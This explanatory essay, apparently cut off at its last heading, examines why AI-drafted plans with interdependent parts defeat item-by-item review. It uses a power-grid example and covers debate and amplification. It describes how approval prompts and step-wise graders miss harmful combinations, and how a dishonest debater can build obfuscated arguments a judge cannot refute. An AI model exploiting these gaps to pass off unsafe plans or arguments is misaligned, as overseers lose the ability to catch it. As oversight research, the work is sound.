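# Why tightly coupled AI-generated plans resist component-by-component human review

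## What is a tightly coupled plan, and how is it reviewed in parts?

A tightly coupled plan is one in which the effect or safety of one part depends strongly on what the other parts do. AI systems now draft plans with many parts, such as software changes, research proposals and long series of actions on a computer. The people responsible for these plans often use component review, which means judging each part on its own and approving the plan if every part passes. This works well when the parts have little effect on each other. When the parts depend on each other, reviewers can pass every part of an unsafe plan, or reject a sound plan because one part fails.

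### A power grid and four proposals

In this invented example, a power grid has 1,150 MW of firm capacity (supply its operator can count on when demand is highest). Demand peaks at 1,000 MW in winter, leaving 150 MW to spare. An AI system proposes to close a 120 MW plant (A), install heat pumps that add 100 MW to the winter peak (B), export 50 MW to a neighbouring grid (C) and build a 130 MW battery (D). The example counts the battery's full 130 MW as firm capacity, which a real planner would not take for granted because batteries run down.

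| Part | Change in the margin | Margin if only this part goes ahead | Verdict on the part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: close the plant | −120 MW | 30 MW | approve |
| B: install heat pumps | −100 MW | 50 MW | approve |
| C: export power | −50 MW | 100 MW | approve |
| D: build the battery | +130 MW | 280 MW | reject as a needless cost |

Every figure in the table is correct, but a reviewer who works from it approves A, B and C, rejects D, and leaves the grid 120 MW short at the winter peak (150 − 120 − 100 − 50 = −120). The full plan, with the battery, leaves a 10 MW surplus.

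A reviewer who strikes out the failing part and approves the rest is applying a looser rule than component review as defined above. The strict rule would have rejected the whole plan because of D, which would also be a mistake, since the plan is sound. If the AI system had proposed only A, B and C, every part would have passed and the review would have missed the shortage.

The megawatts in this example add up, but the shortage that A, B and C cause together is larger than the sum of the shortages they cause alone. An interaction is the difference between what parts do together and the sum of what each does alone. A, B and C each leave 0 MW of demand unmet alone and 120 MW unmet together, so their interaction is 120 MW of shortage. The battery prevents no shortage on today's grid, but it prevents all 120 MW when added with the other three parts. Both effects occur because a shortage begins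 only once the margin is used up, and no single part uses it all. A and B together exceed the margin by 70 MW, and A and C exceed it by 20 MW, while B and C use it up exactly.

A more careful reviewer might recompute the margin after each approval. If the reviewer starts with A, 30 MW remains, and both B and C must be refused. If the reviewer starts with C and then B, nothing remains, and A must be refused. The battery never looks necessary, because the margin never falls below zero. Neither order causes an outage, but the reviewer has rejected a plan that works, and the order of review determines which parts are approved.

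A plan is separable if a reviewer can judge each part correctly without knowing the others. Whether a plan is separable depends on its surroundings as well as its contents. If the same four proposals were made for a grid with 1,500 MW of firm capacity, A, B and C together would still leave 230 MW to spare. The verdicts reached by reviewing each proposal separately would then all be correct, including the rejection of the battery.

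On the smaller grid, the reviewer of the plant closure needs a fact about the battery, which an interface condition can supply. An interface condition is a written statement of what one part of the plan needs from the others and what it must provide to them. The condition for the closure might read, "The plant closes only after the battery is in service." The condition for the battery might be that it must deliver 130 MW for as long as the winter peak lasts. The AI system's plan contained the battery but no interface conditions, so a reader of part A had no reason to look at part D.

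### Two older accounts of coupling

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) considered when a system can be studied through its parts. He called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem then behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

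Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, those within a room reach nearly the same temperature after several hours, though the rooms may still differ widely. After several days the whole building is almost uniform. Simon described the building with a table of numbers *r*<sub>ij</sub>, the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of difference. The number is large for neighbours within a room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. When the cubicles are listed room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is at most some small ε. Once temperatures within each room have evened out,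 one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

Component review treats the numbers outside the blocks as zero. How much harm this does depends on the tolerance. Simon remarked that fewer systems qualify as nearly decomposable when ε is required to be smaller. For a plan, ε should be judged against the safety margin rather than the size of the parts. The full grid plan has 10 MW to spare, so an overlooked interaction of 11 MW would cause a shortage, even though it is small compared with a 120 MW plant. The two time scales also matter, because a short trial of one part can show no problems before slower effects reach the other parts.

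Simon also noticed that when people outline something complex, they can record the relations among the major parts and the relations inside each part, but details that link a subpart of one heading to a subpart of another have no place in the outline and tend to get lost. An itemised plan is an outline, and the link between the plant closure and the battery is one of those details.

The other standard account comes from the study of accidents. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished two dimensions of risk, tight versus loose coupling and complex versus linear interactions. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, lists the marks of each. In a tightly coupled system, operators cannot delay a process or change the order of its steps, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or personnel. In an interactively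 complex system, several failures, possibly small, can combine in ways that designers did not anticipate and that procedures and training do not cover. Such complexity is associated with interconnected subsystems, feedback loops and indirect information about the system's internal state. A system can be tightly coupled without being complex, or complex without being tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when a component fails, people can understand what happened but cannot isolate the failure. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can find a substitute for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a mistaken decision.

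Perrow's tight coupling therefore means little slack and little time, whereas here the phrase means mutual dependence. If the operator can put off closing the plant for a year, the grid plan has slack and is loosely coupled in Perrow's sense, but the closure still depends just as much on the battery. Later writers on safety have moved towards the second meaning. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe a tightly coupled system as a highly interdependent one, in which a change in one part can rapidly affect others. They add that Perrow concentrated on accidents that begin with failures, whereas components that work properly can also interact in unsafe ways. No component fails in the grid example either, since the plant closes on schedule and the heat pumps work.

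### Where component review of AI work occurs

People, and increasingly other AI systems, judge AI work in parts in at least five settings:

- Users approve an agent's actions one at a time, an agent being an AI system that carries out a task through a series of steps. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such approval in 15 of 21 production systems, mostly for single commands or calls.
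- Users review a written plan before work starts, as in xAI's *Plan Mode*, where a coding agent drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything. This becomes component review when the reader goes down the list and passes each item on its own merits.
- Graders score a plan against a rubric, a list of separate requirements. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, scored AI-written research plans on ten items each and took the fraction satisfied as the score.
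- Developers reward single steps of reasoning during training, in place of or alongside the final answer. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) the total process reward is the proportion of correct steps.
- Some schemes for scalable oversight, meaning methods that should let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided, rely on decomposition: they split a question into subquestions, sometimes over and over, and recombine the answers. Amplification works this way. Debate, a related scheme, instead has two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and their dispute can narrow to a single point for the judge to settle.

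These forms of review differ a good deal in how much of the rest of the plan a reviewer can see. Reviewers see the least when they approve single actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, point out that an approval prompt shows only the next step, while the evidence needed to judge that step may lie several steps back. Wang and colleagues' survey suggests that this narrow view is the common case. The most informative displays, such as a side-by-side view of changes to a file or a summary of the whole plan, come with the rarer kinds of approval, and the usual prompt is a raw command on a single line.

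Software can also review single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace the user as the default reviewer of each action by the company's coding agent. The check uses some context, such as the state of the code repository, but still reviews one action at a time, though users still get whole plans to approve.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a general move from judging only final answers to judging individual steps, using models trained for the purpose. According to *VeriGate* (2026), such a model scores the next step given the prompt and the reasoning so far, so the score doesn't take later steps into account. Someone who read the grid plan in the same way, from A to D, would object at B, where the margin drops to −70 MW, without knowing that the plan later adds a battery.

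Rubrics can include a check on the whole plan. Goel and colleagues' grader counted an item as satisfied only if the relevant section of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines, one of which was consistency with the overall plan. This helps guard against contradictions, but the final score is still a fraction, so a research plan that lacks one indispensable element can score nine out of ten. A three-part grid plan without its battery would have scored fairly well on a rubric with one item per part.

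### Why people review in parts

The most obvious reason to review a plan in parts is to save time. Simon's example of a safe, which he used to explain problem solving, shows how much time this can save. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so opening it by blind trial takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about five hundred attempts are enough, because the burglar can solve one dial at a time. A separable plan is like the defective safe because a verdict on one part stays valid whatever happens to the rest. In a tightly coupled plan, the reviewer may have to consider combinations of parts, and four parts that can each go ahead or not have sixteen possible combinations.

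Testing the whole plan is often impractical too, so reviewers are left to judge it on paper against a list. Goel and colleagues say the ideal evaluation is to carry out a research plan and observe the results, but experiments are slow and expensive, and many open-ended scientific questions have no digital simulator. In medicine, trial and error with a flawed plan also raises ethical concerns.

Organisations that run many agents ration human attention further. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes levels of human involvement that range from approving every action, to approving only significant or critical steps, to merely observing. It calls continuous oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale and recommends checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Practice seems to follow a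 similar rule. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found human approval in 36% of a public corpus of agent loops (specifications for agents that repeat a task with little prompting), concentrated where actions were destructive, financial, external or in live production systems. Selecting actions by what each could do alone is a sensible use of scarce attention, but an action that is harmless alone and dangerous in combination may never reach a person.

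Expertise is also limited, and dividing a plan lets each specialist judge the part they know. A power engineer can assess the plant closure, a building engineer the heat pumps, and a trader the export contract, without understanding the other subjects. The weakness of this arrangement is that the winter margin belongs to none of their subjects in particular. Simon doubted that people could do much better with systems that lack a nearly decomposable structure, because analysing them would require tracking more interactions among elementary parts than human memory and computation can handle. He thought such systems might to a considerable extent escape our understanding.

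Finally, review in parts produces a clear record of who approved what, which matters when someone has to assign responsibility afterwards. IMDA warns that accountability becomes diffuse when several actors handle different stages of an agent's work. How much a signature on each part helps with this depends on what the record preserves. *Guarded Commits* (2026) notes that when approval happens outside the system that runs the workflow, the log may keep the outcome without the evidence the reviewer looked at. For a tightly coupled plan, the most important evidence is what the reviewer assumed about the other parts. An investigator of the grid shortage could find three approvals and one rejection, each backed by arithmetic that was correct for a grid where none of the other proposals had gone ahead.

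## When does approving every part guarantee the whole?

If the effects of a plan's parts simply add up, a reviewer who has measured each part alone knows what the whole plan will do. Otherwise, the reviewer is missing something that standard algebra can identify.

### Splitting a plan's value into terms

Let *V*(*S*) be the value of the outcome when the set of parts *S* goes ahead, and *V*(∅) the value of the status quo, when nothing does. For a plan with three parts,

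*V*(1,2,3) = *V*(∅) + (*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> + *v*<sub>3</sub>) + (*v*<sub>12</sub> + *v*<sub>13</sub> + *v*<sub>23</sub>) + *v*<sub>123</sub>

A single term such as *v*<sub>1</sub> is the change that part 1 makes alone, *V*(1) − *V*(∅). A pair term is the change two parts make together beyond their single effects, so *v*<sub>12</sub> = *V*(1,2) − *V*(∅) − *v*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>2</sub>. The triple term is the change left after subtracting the single and pair terms, and plans with more parts also have a term for every group of four, five and so on. Geneticists use the same expansion to study mutations. In *Soft Modes as a Predictive Framework for Low Dimensional Biological Systems*, an organism's fitness is the fitness of an unmutated reference plus a term for each mutation, pair, triple and so on.

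A reviewer who compares one part with the status quo measures its single term. Reviewing every part this way gives the first bracket but none of the others. If all the interaction terms are zero, the first bracket is enough. A plan whose parts are each an improvement alone is then an improvement by the sum of those amounts, and deleting a part that fails always makes the plan better. Strict component review would still reject a plan whose parts are worth 10, 10 and −1, although the plan is an improvement overall, but it would never approve a bad plan. Approving every part is also safe if the interaction terms are positive in total. It can approve a harmful plan when the interaction terms are negative in total and outweigh the single terms.

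Spare capacity on the example grid is additive, so if the reviewers reported their numbers instead of their verdicts, anyone could add them up and find the shortage. The shortage itself isn't additive. The table splits it into terms, where a positive term means more unmet demand. The terms it omits are all zero, including the four single ones.

| Parts | Shortage if only these go ahead | Interaction term |
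|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 MW | +70 |
| A, C | 20 MW | +20 |
| A, B, C | 120 MW | +30 |
| A, B, D | 0 MW | −70 |
| A, C, D | 0 MW | −20 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 MW | −30 |

Checking pairs of parts also gives the wrong answer on this grid. The plant closure (A) fails when paired with either the heat pumps (B) or the export contract (C), so a reviewer who rejects any plan containing a failing pair would reject the full plan, even though it works. Adding up the pair terms gives a predicted shortage of 90 MW for the full plan. Adding the three-way terms lowers the prediction to 30 MW, and it reaches the correct figure of zero only when the four-way term is included.

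Conversely, every pair can pass review when the whole plan fails. With 1,250 MW of firm capacity and no battery, any two of A, B and C would fit within the margin, but all three together would leave the grid 20 MW short.

The terms also depend on the starting point. The battery (D) is useless on today's grid but essential to the full plan. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* describes the same difficulty in proteins, where a mutation's effect depends on the reference used, and recommends averaging over many backgrounds. The battery's average effect over the eight possible combinations of the other parts is 26.25 MW. That fairly summarizes how useful the battery tends to be, but the reviewer needs its effect in the one combination that the plan proposes.

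Two recent papers prove the corresponding result for AI systems. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, shows that two agents can jointly reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, if the capability requires something from each of them. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from public benchmarks contained a step that needed several things at once, but this figure counts dependencies, most of which may be harmless. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the paper's checking method. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that agents which are provably safe separately can behave unsafely as a group, so separate proofs of safety are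 not enough unless interface conditions connect them.

### How many combinations need checking?

A plan with 20 parts has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets (2<sup>20</sup>). At one minute per check, a reviewer would need just over three hours for the pairs, 19 hours for the triples and about two years without a break for the subsets. Exhaustive checking is possible for somewhat smaller systems if each test is quick. *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein* reports measurements for all 8,192 combinations of 13 mutations, and every interaction term computed from them.

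Most plans should need far fewer checks, because most pairs of parts don't interact. Suppose the 20 parts fall into five groups of four and interact only within their groups, like the rooms in Simon's building. Each group has 15 non-empty combinations, so 75 checks against the status quo cover the whole plan.

This assumes that the reviewer knows the groups. Kang (2024) shows in *Learning to Understand* that far fewer tests can be enough even without that knowledge. If only *K* of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms are non-zero, Kang's algorithm can find them with a number of tests proportional to *Kn*. If no interaction involves more than *t* parts, the number is proportional to *Kt* log *n*. With 20 parts and 30 non-zero terms, *Kn* is 600. The guarantee holds for large problems under certain assumptions, and constant factors could raise the actual number of tests. The method also requires testing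 whichever combinations the algorithm selects, which is feasible with a simulator but not for a person reading a plan on paper.

Many interactions can come from one simple rule. All six non-zero interaction terms in the grid arise because a shortage begins when the margin falls below zero. The result for all 16 combinations can be worked out from just five numbers, the starting margin and the four changes to it. *Soft Modes* calls the genetic version of this "global epistasis", in which fitness is a curved function of one underlying trait and each mutation adds its own amount to that trait. When parts interact only by drawing on a shared quantity such as money, memory or electrical capacity, a reviewer who identifies that quantity can keep a running total instead of checking millions of subsets.

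A plan with a great many weak interactions may be the hardest for a reviewer. *Deciphering polymorphism in 61,157 Escherichia coli genomes via epistatic sequence landscapes* describes something like this in bacteria. The researchers used a statistical model to predict the effects of pairs of mutations found together in nature, and saw no clear difference between a pair's effect and the sum of its two single effects. Even so, a mutation's effect depended strongly on its context, which they suggest was because many small couplings had accumulated.

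In a hypothetical plan, each of 20 parts is worth 5 alone, and each pair loses 1 through interaction. Any two parts are worth 9 together, so all 190 pairs look fine. But any eleven parts together are worth 0 (55 − 55), and the full plan is worth −90 (100 − 190). A reviewer who dismissed each interaction as too small to matter would have approved it.

### When each part will probably work

Reviewers are rarely certain, so a pass often means only that a part will probably work. If a plan needs all ten of its parts and each has a 95% chance of working, the chance that the whole plan works could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

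To see why, imagine 100 equally likely futures, with each part failing in five of them. If all ten parts fail in the same five futures, the plan works in the other 95. It can't do better than that, because a plan that needs every part works no more often than its least reliable part. At the other extreme, no two parts ever fail in the same future. The failures then take up 50 futures and the plan works in the remaining 50. It can't do worse, since ten parts with five failures each can spoil at most 50 futures. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that part *i* works, the general rule is

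max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)) ≤ P(all parts work) ≤ the smallest *p*<sub>i</sub>

If each part has a 5% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that none of 10 parts fails is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. With 20 parts, it drops to about 36%, and the lower bound without assuming independence falls to zero.

Whether failures are independent makes little difference to how reliable each part must be. For a ten-part plan to have at least a 95% chance of success however the failures are related, each part needs a 99.5% chance. If the failures were known to be independent, 99.49% would be enough. A team that wants reliable plans could therefore divide the permitted risk among the parts without working out how the failures are related.

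The plan is most likely to succeed when its parts fail together, because one failure is enough to ruin it and further failures in the same future do no more harm. With backups, failing together makes success less likely. If either of two backups would be enough and each fails 5% of the time, both fail in 0.25% of futures when they are independent, but in 5% when they always fail together.

All of this assumes that 95% is a part's chance of working within the plan as carried out. Its chance of working alone may be different. On the example grid, A, B and C are each certain to cause no shortage alone. Putting 100% into the rule for all three gives a 100% chance of success, but carrying them out together is certain to cause a shortage. The safest estimate to ask for is the chance that a part works given that the earlier parts are in place and working. Multiplying ten such estimates of 95% gives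 the plan's exact chance of success, about 60%, whether or not the failures are independent.

### The theory of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster studied what happens to the rules for an ideal outcome when policymakers can't satisfy one of them. These rules, called the Paretian conditions, say that for any two goods, the rate at which consumers would swap one for the other should equal the rate at which producers can switch from making one to making the other. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), the conventional wisdom had been to satisfy these conditions where possible, even if they didn't hold elsewhere. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that once a constraint blocks one condition, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

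Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, presents the proof as a general result about optimisation. The goal *F*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>) is to be maximised within a limit *G*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>) = 0. *F*<sub>i</sub> is the gain from slightly more of *x*<sub>i</sub>, and *G*<sub>i</sub> is how much of the limit that uses up. At the ideal point, *F*<sub>i</sub>/*F*<sub>n</sub> = *G*<sub>i</sub>/*G*<sub>n</sub> for every *i*. If something forces *F*<sub>1</sub>/*F*<sub>n</sub> = *k* *G*<sub>1</sub>/*G*<sub>n</sub>, where *k* is not 1, solving the problem again with this extra constraint multiplies the right-hand side of each remaining condition by a correction factor. The factor depends partly on how *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>n</sub> change as *x*<sub>i</sub> changes, which is a kind of interaction. The original conditions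 still hold only if *F* and *G* meet certain separability requirements, which Wiens regards as very restrictive.

Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, gives an example in which welfare is *ab* + *bc* + *ca*, where the letters are amounts of apples, bananas and cherries, and a formula limits the possible amounts. The ideal is 0.577 apples and 0.668 each of bananas and cherries, for a welfare of 1.218. Daoust then blocks one of the two ideal ratios. Keeping to the other, with equal amounts of bananas and cherries, gives a welfare of about 1.097, but the best possible result is 1.108, with 0.626 bananas and 0.946 cherries. The loss from following the old rule is small here, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the loss in other cases.

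The right adjustment can change direction. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls an example of a country that makes one good and imports two others, with a fixed tariff on the second import. Without other distortions, the ideal tariff on the first import would be zero. With the second tariff in place, the first tariff should be higher than the second if people use the first import together with the domestic good, and lower but still positive if the first import is a substitute for both other goods. If people use the two imports together, the government should subsidise the first. A customs expert who had to approve the first tariff without asking about the second couldn't tell whether to recommend a tax or a subsidy.

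The economists Davis and Whinston objected that the theorem doesn't apply where parts of the economy are separable. Lipsey agreed, but said he knew of few cases, if any, where anyone had demonstrated this. The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that the theorem concerns ratios between quantities, and that getting close to an ideal may still make sense if its ingredients are separable goods and more of each is always better.

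Economists also disagree about what to do when nobody can calculate the second-best answer. Ng argued that following the ideal rules piece by piece is then the best policy under quite general conditions. Lipsey (2012) rejected this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*. Ng replied in *Theory of third best* that useful piecemeal policies may exist if people apply them properly. Lipsey also favours piecemeal improvements, provided they rest on evidence and judgement about the specific context.

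When several specialists review a plan, the theorem implies that a professional standard that is right when the rest of the plan is ideal may be wrong once another part falls short. If the grid's supplier can deliver only a 100 MW battery, the full plan is 20 MW short, and one remedy is to cut the export from 50 MW to 30 MW. A trader who hasn't heard about the battery will still approve the full 50 MW because the export contract hasn't changed, and that approval is correct by the standards of the trade.

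### Packages that nobody chose

Committees often vote on a plan item by item. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) showed in *The paradox of multiple elections* that when people vote yes or no on each of three propositions, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose out of the eight possible.

Three reviewers can each vote for a plan that works and still jointly approve one that fails. Suppose they are considering proposals A, B and C on the grid with 1,250 MW of firm capacity, where any two proposals fit but all three cause a shortage. Each reviewer understands this and votes for only two proposals: one for A and B, another for A and C, and the last for B and C. Every proposal wins by two votes to one, so all three go ahead and the grid is 20 MW short.

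In a draft of the same work, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker explain how a package with no supporters can win. Item-by-item voting is equivalent to a points system in which a package gains one point for each item on which it agrees with a ballot and loses one for each disagreement. With three items, a package gets 3 points from a ballot that matches it and 1 point from a ballot that differs on one item. The package of A, B and C gets 1 point from each of the three reviewers, and its total of 3 is the highest. Brams and colleagues call this indirect support "incoherent".

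The most striking real case is from Los Angeles County in 1990, where about 1.8 million people voted on 28 statewide propositions and none of them chose the combination that won in the county. But with 268 million possible combinations, this isn't very surprising. Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are a better example. The winning result was yes, no, yes, which fewer than 6% of voters had chosen, while 26% had voted yes to all three and 25% no to all three. Even this doesn't prove that voters were unhappy with the result, since a package that is nobody's first choice could be an acceptable compromise. In a safety review, though, the compromise may be the one combination of parts that doesn't work.

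Voting on the items one after another helps only partly. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) studied sequential voting by strategic voters and showed that changing the order of the issues cannot completely prevent such paradoxes. Brams and colleagues suggest letting people vote for every whole package they find acceptable, or rank the packages, though they expect ranking more than about eight packages to be burdensome.

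When a different specialist approves each part, the final package has even less support behind it. The power engineer, the building engineer and the trader have each approved one change to today's grid, but the plan makes all three changes together, which none of them has considered. More approvals of single parts don't help, because at least one person has to approve the combination.

### Three kinds of failure

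Component review can approve a bad whole, as it does when the AI system proposes only A, B and C. This happens only when parts that pass alone do harm together, and the reviewer gets no warning because every part passes. Daoust's example is a person who enjoys driving and enjoys alcohol but is worse off combining them.

Reviewing parts separately can also lead a reviewer to reject a good whole. Some parts are useless or harmful alone but valuable together, like a car and its fuel. *MoCHI* notes that two mutations in a protein, each disruptive alone, can together restore a bond between two sites. A reviewer who tested them separately would reject both. Rejecting a good plan loses its benefit, which is usually less serious than an accident, and the failed part at least gives the reviewer a reason to ask why the plan includes it.

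A reviewer who edits the AI system's plan can turn a sound proposal into a dangerous one, as when someone strikes out the battery and approves the rest. Reviewers are especially likely to remove safeguards, which tend to look unnecessary when the hazard they guard against comes from another part of the plan.

This last failure can't occur in Spera's model, where capabilities only accumulate. Every subset of a safe set is therefore safe, so a reviewer can delete parts freely, and a list of forbidden combinations is enough to protect the system. Such a list isn't enough for the grid, because A and B are unsafe together but safe once the battery is added. Before relying on a list, a reviewer should find out whether any part of the plan exists to make another part safe.

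Reviewers who compared each part with the full plan instead of the status quo would see why the battery is there, since removing it causes a shortage. But if the plan contained two such batteries, removing either one would still leave the grid in surplus, so two reviewers working separately could each remove a battery as redundant and leave the grid with none.

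## How do debate and amplification handle parts that depend on each other?

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three schemes for scalable oversight: iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate. Each divides the work of judging an AI system's output, so each needs a way to combine judgements about the pieces into a judgement about the whole. With a tightly coupled plan, most of the difficulty lies in combining those judgements.

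### Who splits the question and who recombines the answers

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person who faces a question too hard to answer alone asks a copy of an AI system a subquestion, and can use the answer to choose the next one. The person then combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. The developers train the AI system to give that final answer directly, which makes it a slightly better assistant. They repeat the process so that the system gradually learns to answer harder questions.

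One of their examples compares two designs for a public transit system. The person asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what risks each one carries. Copies of the AI system can split these questions further, for instance into forecasts of ridership and comparisons with similar construction projects. Weighing the answers takes value judgements, and the training defines a good answer only by how the person combines the subanswers.

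The scheme assumes that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, and it learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. A hand-written program split up the problems, so, as they point out, the results don't show whether people can split up real tasks. The research organisation Ought later tested that with human participants.

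In the grid example, whether amplification catches the shortage depends on which subquestions the person asks. Suppose the AI system has proposed only A, B and C. If the person asks whether each proposal would cause a shortage, they will approve the plan. They will find the shortage if they ask how much each proposal changes the winter margin, but they will only do that if they know that the proposals share a margin or think to ask what the proposals share.

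*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) described recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification. The method splits the evaluation of a finished piece of work. A reward model learns from a user's feedback to predict what the user would approve of, and is then used to train an agent. When the agent's work is too complex for the user to judge, agents trained earlier on simpler tasks help. For a fantasy novel, these agents might summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose, and the user would combine their reports into one evaluation.

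Each of these helpers looks at one aspect of the whole book, whereas component review would give each reviewer a chapter. A helper who summarises the plot can notice that chapter 3 contradicts chapter 20. The scheme depends on a complete list of aspects, because the agent may optimise anything left off the list in an arbitrary direction. In the grid example, somebody would have to put "winter margin" on the list. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for omissions. They leave open whether the helpers' mistakes grow as each generation of agents helps to train the next.

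*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human then judges which gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, and nothing about beaches or weather. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, a single path through the tree is evidence about all of it. This assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

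A counting example shows how debate recombines pieces. Alice states how many primes lie below some very large number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues say that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that it may not give the right outcome in general.

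When parts interact, debate has an advantage over amplification because an opponent looks for the weak point and gains by finding it. In amplification, a person, or a model trained to imitate one, chooses the subquestions. If Alice defends the plan made up of A, B and C, Bob can add up their effects on the margin, and the judge can check the sum. Debate can therefore expose an interaction that no human reviewer would have thought to ask about, if the opponent can find it.

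### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which the debaters and the judge were all people. The debaters argued about physics problems involving an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but couldn't solve the problems themselves.

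Two of the difficulties came from links between claims, and rule changes dealt with both. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression. The honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, but none was false. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which answer the claims so far support, and let the debaters dispute that too.

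The other difficulty arose when the honest debater knew that two claims couldn't both be true but didn't know which was false. Giving each a 50% chance made it look as if both could be true. A judge who treated the claims as independent would put the chance of that at 25%. Under the new rule, debaters state the probability of each claim given the earlier ones. The honest debater can then give the first claim a 50% chance and the second a 0% chance if the first is true, which rules out both being true.

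Researchers studying debate found no fix for obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument has a flaw somewhere that neither side can locate, though each step looks plausible. Such arguments are easy to build. To defend a false statement *F*, a debater picks some statement *S* that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "*S*" and "*S* implies *F*". Exactly one of these is false, the first if *S* is false and the second if *S* is true. The debater then defends each in the same way with a new statement. Ten rounds produce 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them.

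For example, let *N* be the product of two very large secret primes. A quick test shows that *N* isn't prime, so both debaters know it has factors. But nobody knows a quick way to find them on an ordinary computer, and RSA encryption relies on this.

Alice dishonestly claims that *N* has no factors apart from 1 and itself. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so Alice divides the range from 2 to √*N* into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false, because only the smaller of the two primes lies in this range. Bob knows that one claim is false but not which one, so he has a one in ten chance of guessing right. Alice then splits the interval Bob picks into ten more, and so on.

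For RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits, the range contains about 10<sup>308</sup> numbers. It takes about 308 rounds to narrow this to one number, and if Bob guesses every time, he has about one chance in 10<sup>308</sup> of ending at the factor. The judge would almost always test a number that doesn't divide *N*, find that Alice's last claim was correct and declare her the winner.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, since Bob could explain that proving a number has factors is much easier than finding them. The physics arguments were harder to expose. Honest arguments about the same problems were also long, with around 30 claims in trees that were less than half complete, and a mistake in any one of many claims would have undermined them too. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim for the honest side to win. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues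 (2025) note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that obfuscated arguments let a dishonest debater force a draw under the classic rules, where a debater who can't identify the flaw loses.

Amplification has the same weakness. A reply below Barnes and Christiano's post describes the equivalent problem as splitting a question into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. The person who recombines the answers can't always tell such a split from a good one without expanding the whole tree of subquestions.

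Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debated argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw in it when its conclusion is wrong. This holds when the argument is short, or when it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### Writing out the whole argument

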